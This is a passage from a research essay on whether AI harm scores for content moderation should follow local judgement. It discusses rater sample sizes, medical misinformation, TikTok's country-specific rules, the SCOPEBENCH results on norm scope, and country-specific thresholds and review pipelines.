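Five raters per country, as in CREHate, give a decent estimate of the average rating but a poor estimate of the difference between countries. *D3CODE* has at least three raters per item from each region, but each region contains two to four countries, so an item often has only one or two raters per country.

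Simulations of a related problem also support using more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to show that one model's average error was significantly smaller than another's.

More posts can't raise the ceiling in the last column, but they make the estimate more precise, so a difference with low reliability can still be useful. Lord (1958) made this argument about test scores in *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores*. Hedge and colleagues calculate that detecting a true correlation of 0.3 takes 84 participants with perfect measures and 239 if both measures have a reliability of 0.6. Our sample consists of posts instead of participants, and we would need about 310 posts with five raters per country and no noise in the models. CREHate is large enough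 for an overall test, but not for separate tests on the 150 posts from each country outside the US.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every rating were independent, when one unusually strict person may rate dozens of posts. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using toxicity ratings that people had made in batches of 20 comments. They needed 500 ratings to show that one model was more accurate than a deliberately worsened copy when the simulation ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it included them. Confidence intervals for β should therefore come from resampling the raters as well as the posts.

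Choosing posts on which the two countries' ratings are less correlated may be cheaper than hiring more raters. If the countries' averages correlated at 0.50 instead of 0.75, each still with a reliability of 0.85, the difference between them would have a reliability of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Reaching 0.70 with the original posts would take about 30 raters per country.

In some harm categories, labels barely vary between locales. *XDecideBench* (2026) compares the labels for English items with those that raters in 37 other locales gave to versions of the same items. On three-level scales, the labels matched 97.6% of the time for self-harm but only 74.0% for identity attacks, so even a perfect model would have almost no local differences to track for self-harm.

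A post can divide individuals without dividing countries. Davani and colleagues drew half of their items from comments with toxicity scores around the middle of the scale, where they expected the most disagreement. A comment that divides raters evenly within every country adds noise and doesn't reveal local differences in sensitivity. Lee and colleagues' method of searching for posts that contain locally hateful words seems better for finding posts that divide countries.

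Two people from the post's own country also rated each candidate before the final set was chosen. That is sensible, but the analysis should use new raters. Some posts will be selected because the first raters happened to be unusually strict, so reusing their ratings would make the countries look more different than they are. The experiment should also include a random sample of ordinary posts, to show how much local sensitivity matters in everyday moderation.

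The experiment would be feasible to run. With 1,000 test posts, five countries and 25 raters per post in each country, it needs 125,000 ratings. If each person rates 40 posts, as in *D3CODE*, it needs 3,125 people, fewer than the 4,309 who took part in that study. CREHate's existing 39,500 ratings could serve as the training labels.

### What changes for medical claims

The experiment can use raters' judgement as the standard for hate speech, but raters may be wrong about medical facts, and a model that follows them will copy their mistakes. Medical experts should therefore decide whether each medical claim is true before anyone rates its harm, and record the date and the evidence. Where whether a claim is true depends on local conditions, such as an outbreak or the approval of a drug, they need to decide separately for each country.

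Raters would then answer separate questions about whether they have seen the claim, whether they believe it, how much harm it would do in their country if people believed it, and whether it breaks the written policy. The models should also score truth, harm and policy violation separately. For a claim about how the body works, the truth scores should be the same in every country, and only the harm scores could reasonably differ.

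Belief can still affect the harm ratings, because people who think a remedy works won't consider it dangerous. To measure this effect, researchers could tell a random half of the raters that the claim is false before they answer. In the earlier example, 68% of raters flagged a claim in one country and 43% in the other, only because fewer people in the second country knew it was false. Among raters who had been told, 72% would flag it in both countries (0.8 × 0.9). Any gap that remains in the informed half reflects views about harm or the rules. Researchers should measure tracking in that half, since a model that matches only the uninformed half has learned what people believe.

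For medical misinformation, researchers would keep the claim and change the circumstances rather than the ethnic group, for example by stating that malaria is common in the area or absent from it. They would also include true statements with the same vocabulary, such as accurate advice about vaccine side effects, to catch models that react only to the word "vaccine". Giving a model details of an outbreak or drug approval that came after its training would show whether it can use new local facts.

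Even informed raters can only guess at the harm, so epidemiologists could estimate it for each country. Their estimates would provide a second standard for judging the models' harm scores. The public and the epidemiologists may well disagree, and a model's scores can't track both where they do.

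## When should a harm score follow local judgement?

A model that tracked local judgement perfectly would also reproduce local prejudices and mistakes, so whether a platform should follow local judgement depends on what it is asking people to judge. People who live in a country usually know best what a post means there, and they may know how much damage it could do. But a medical claim doesn't become true because most people accept it, and a majority's dislike of a group doesn't justify giving that group less protection from abuse.

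### What global rules miss

Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. They interviewed moderators, company staff and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. The platforms they studied took three approaches:

| Approach | Platforms | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
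| Global: largely the same rules everywhere | Meta, X, YouTube | Simple to apply, and may be harder for governments to bend | Misses local meanings |
| Local: some rules vary by country or region | TikTok, Reddit, Quora, ShareChat | More sensitive to language and culture | Can stop users from challenging local norms |
| Multi-country: rules and moderators for each country | JamiiForums | Moderators know the local law and context | Hard to run on a large scale |

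Many of the platforms' global rules come from American law and norms. Tamil speakers told the researchers that platforms left up caste-based harassment because the rules didn't mention caste. Former Quechua moderators, who worked from rules written in Spanish, left up some harmful posts because the terms in them had no Spanish equivalent. A model trained on these moderators' decisions would learn to give such posts low harm scores.

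A platform can remove too much content and too little at the same time. Among the Tamil speakers in the survey, 82% were worried about the spread of hate speech, and 58% said a platform had removed or restricted their own content. These figures are self-reported, so they don't show how many of the removals or restrictions were mistakes.

### TikTok's local rules

TikTok moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but not if it came from Tunisia. Creators in Kenya could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, while creators in Tanzania could not. The moderators often forgot which interpretation applied where.

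TikTok's earlier guidelines for Turkey, which leaked to the Guardian in 2019, went much further. *TikTok and WeChat* (Ryan, Fritz and Impiombato, 2020) lists the banned content, which included gay couples holding hands or kissing, news about gay groups, and slogans supporting gay rights. Turkish law didn't require most of these bans, and homosexuality has been legal there since the nineteenth century. TikTok's owner said it had retired the guidelines in May 2019.

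The company's idea of local norms could also be wrong. In *'They delete everything'*, Soylu interviewed Nese Idil, who had supervised TikTok moderators in Istanbul. Idil recalled that superiors at first wanted to keep out videos of people with dogs because they thought such videos were un-Islamic and provocative, although Turkey is a dog-friendly country. Idil had lost the job and was pursuing a bullying case, so this account needs some caution. TikTok didn't deny it outright, but replied that its early guidelines were blunt and no longer in use.

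Some restrictions also affected people in other countries. Ryan and colleagues, whose work the US State Department partly funded, found that TikTok suppressed LGBTQ hashtags in at least eight languages. A search for "gay" in Russian returned a blank page wherever the user lived. According to the BBC's *TikTok admits restricting some LGBT hashtags*, TikTok acknowledged restricting some terms as part of a "localised" approach. It attributed some restrictions to local laws, some to people using the terms to find pornography, and some to error.

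Even if the Turkish guidelines had matched majority opinion exactly, a video of two men holding hands would still attack nobody. A hate speech rule is supposed to protect people from abuse, and a hostile majority can undermine it by objecting to harmless posts from a group it dislikes and by tolerating attacks on that group. A model that tracked this majority's judgement would make both mistakes.

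The case for deferring to local norms is fairly persuasive for swearing or the tone of an insult, but much weaker for rules that silence the people a norm disadvantages. A company in California or Beijing has no obvious right to decide what Turks may see, and if it ignores local expectations, the government may block the whole platform, which would leave gay users worse off. But the people a norm disadvantages have the most to lose, and they need to be able to argue against it.

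### Whose judgement?

A majority vote can almost completely hide the views of the people a post attacks. Suppose a post attacks a minority that makes up 5% of the population, and 90% of the minority call it hateful, compared with 30% of everyone else. The overall share is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33, only three points higher than the share among everyone else. A model could match that overall figure exactly and still leave up a post that most of the minority consider hateful.

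Asking the targeted group separately would reveal the disagreement. Its members are more likely to know the slurs and their history. But they can disagree with each other, and giving any offended group the final say would let it suppress criticism. One Indian company told Elswah and colleagues that it prohibited criticism of Periyar, a philosopher whom many South Indians revere, in Tamil but not in other Indian languages. That rule follows local sensitivity, but it protects a philosopher's reputation rather than a vulnerable group.

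Companies can also consult experts. TikTok (2023) describes an advisory council of academics and civil society groups for the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey. A council like this can include people whose views would lose a majority vote, but only if the company invites them.

Local moderators can explain a reference that outsiders would miss, but their decisions also reflect the rules they have to apply. The FYI leads in the podcast study were a sensible compromise because moderators could use them to report a local concern without calling the content a violation.

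Courts have legal authority, but a court order isn't good evidence that content is harmful. In September 2026 a Turkish court ordered a block on the news site T24. Bianet's *Turkish independent news outlet’s website, social media accounts blocked over ‘LGBTI+ propaganda’* (2026) reports that the court had found 118 pieces of T24's content to be propaganda. Another order earlier that month covered the accounts of dozens of LGBTQ organisations, journalists and activists. All Out's *Meta and X* says that both companies complied within days. Uniform global rules evidently don't prevent a government from having content blocked.

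A platform that complies with such an order can record it as a legal restriction in one country and keep it out of the training data. Otherwise, a model may learn to score support for gay rights as harmful, even in posts in the same language from other countries.

### A remedy that people trust

Health authorities and medical experts have a stronger claim than the public to decide what is true. Some Mexican and Mexican American families have traditionally treated children's stomach complaints with greta and azarcon, powders that can be mostly lead. A post recommending them for babies is dangerous whether or not its readers trust them.

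Local trust in the powder makes the post more dangerous. Suppose 80% of parents trust the powder in one town and 5% do in another. If only people who distrust it would flag the post, at most 20% of raters would flag it in the first town and at most 95% in the second. If half of the parents who trust the powder would give it to a child after seeing the post, that is 40% of parents in the first town and 2.5% in the second. The post is then 16 times as dangerous in the first town, but the human ratings there are about a fifth as high. A model that tracked those ratings would give the post a lower score in the town where it is more dangerous.

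Local knowledge still matters for the other parts of a medical judgement, such as how familiar a claim is and how much harm it would do. Azarcon is also called "coral" and "Maria Luisa", and a model trained elsewhere might not recognise that these names refer to a remedy. Local doctors may know how many families use it and how easily those families can get a blood test for lead. A platform can use this knowledge without treating the remedy's popularity as evidence that it is safe.

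Health authorities can be wrong. If a ministry endorses a dangerous treatment, that may change what the platform's rules allow, but the model should still base its estimate of whether the treatment works on the medical evidence.

### Can a model tell which norms are local?

If some norms should vary by country and others shouldn't, it would be useful for a model to distinguish them. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 models could do this in *SCOPEBENCH*, using 3,323 norms. They labelled 2,348 as specific to a culture, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, and 975 as universal, such as the prohibition of torture. They took the universal norms mostly from safety datasets and human rights treaties.

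The benchmark's two main errors are scope inflation and scope deflation. Scope inflation means treating a local norm as universal, as a platform would if it enforced one country's dress code worldwide. Scope deflation means treating a universal norm as local, such as dismissing protection from violence as a Western custom.

When asked to label each norm as universal or specific, 14 of the 21 models made more deflation errors than inflation errors. The researchers then asked, for each of four countries in turn, whether the norm was specifically tied to that country's culture. On these questions, every model made more inflation errors. The table gives the error rates of three models, in percent.

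| Model | Deflation, one label | Inflation, one label | Deflation, by country | Inflation, by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 33.0 |

The reversal comes partly from how Liang and colleagues count errors. In the country-by-country format, a "yes" to any of three wrong countries counts as inflation. If a model has a 5% chance of wrongly answering yes for each country, it will inflate 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of local norms. Answering yes for Malaysia on an Indonesian custom doesn't imply that the whole world must follow it, and may even be correct, since neighbouring countries share many customs.

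A model can also have a low error rate just because it rarely answers yes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little inflation in the country-by-country format, but it failed to recognise the norm's own country 65% of the time, compared with only 34% for Llama 4 Maverick. Moving a threshold similarly trades one kind of error for the other.

The benchmark leaves out many of the cases that moderators would find hardest, because the researchers discarded 1,022 of their 4,345 candidate norms when too few annotators confirmed the proposed label. All the norms are in English, and none of the tasks asks a model to score a post. The 100 medical norms come from World Health Organization guidelines and codes of medical ethics, so they don't test whether a model knows that a false cure is false everywhere. Since models' answers depend so much on the format of the question, people should decide which protections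 are universal and write them into the policy, instead of leaving that decision to a model.

### Removal, thresholds and review

Automatic removal requires the strongest evidence that harm scores track local judgement, because nobody checks the decision before it takes effect. Each country's model should track local judgement in a crossed design and pass the tests with swapped names and counter-speech. Researchers need to check the results separately for each targeted group, since a model can do well on average while wrongly flagging a minority's harmless posts. Even if the model passes all these checks, the platform still has to justify following local judgement.

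A platform needs about as much evidence to reduce a post's reach as to remove it, because users can't easily appeal against a restriction they don't know about. Idil told Soylu that TikTok left most of the disfavoured videos up but showed them to fewer people.

A country-specific threshold doesn't require tracking, but it does require calibration. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a post breaks the rules, *M* the cost of missing a violation, and *W* the cost of removing a harmless post. Removal is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means that the threshold should be

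W / (W + M).

The threshold is 0.5 if wrongly removing a post is as bad as missing a violation, and 0.2 if missing a violation is four times as bad. A post about azarcon that scores 0.3 would then come down in a town where many parents use the powder, but not in one where hardly anyone does. The model's estimate of whether the post breaks the rules is the same in both towns, and only the harm from missing a violation differs.

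To check calibration, a platform could have qualified reviewers judge posts with scores around 0.25. About 290 randomly chosen posts would be enough to estimate the share of violations to within five percentage points. The platform would need to repeat this in each country and for each type of rule.

Country-specific thresholds work badly for slurs the model doesn't recognise. If a global model scores a post containing "abbos" at 0.15, the platform would have to lower Australia's threshold to 0.15 to catch it, and would then also remove every other Australian post scoring 0.15 or higher. To catch the slur without those extra removals, the platform needs a model that recognises it.

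The least demanding use of a local model is to send posts to a local reviewer when it scores them much higher than a global model does. To test this, the platform could mix these posts with randomly chosen ones that have similar global scores, then ask reviewers who don't know which is which to pick out those that raise a local concern. If they pick 8% of the high-scoring posts and 2% of the random ones, the difference between the models' scores is useful, even if nobody knows whether the local model understands the posts. If the local model has only learned to raise the scores of all local posts, the two percentages should be about the same.

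Local reviewers aren't always available, so Park and colleagues tested whether foreigners could help. They chose 171 Korean comments that required cultural knowledge and had three copies of GPT-4o judge each one, using automatically written background notes. If all three agreed, their verdict was final. The 28 comments on which they disagreed went to two Indonesian students and one German student, who read the same notes and decided by majority vote.

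The system matched the Korean labels 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. The students got 21 of their 28 comments right (75%), while GPT-4o alone averaged 67% on the same set, a difference of about two comments. In a separate test on 12 comments, the accuracy of three non-Koreans rose from 22% to 61% when they were given the notes. They had already judged the same comments without the notes, so the second look may also have helped.

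Notes can correct a misleading literal reading. Two foreign participants in an earlier part of the study found a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" offensive. Korean raters did not, because "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who cooperated with Japan's colonial rule.

Of the system's 38 errors, 31 never reached a human reviewer because all three copies of GPT-4o agreed on the wrong verdict. In 14 of those 31 cases, all three of the original Korean raters had agreed on the label, so a Korean reviewer would probably have caught the error. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so disagreement between them is a poor way to choose posts for review. Disagreement between a local and a global model might work better, though the study didn't test this.

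Review also takes time. Some moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Kenyans moderated most Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead relies mainly on human moderators and gives them content from their own country, but it has only three million users. A larger platform could reserve this kind of review for posts where its local and global models disagree most, if it hired reviewers from each country and gave them enough time to read the background.
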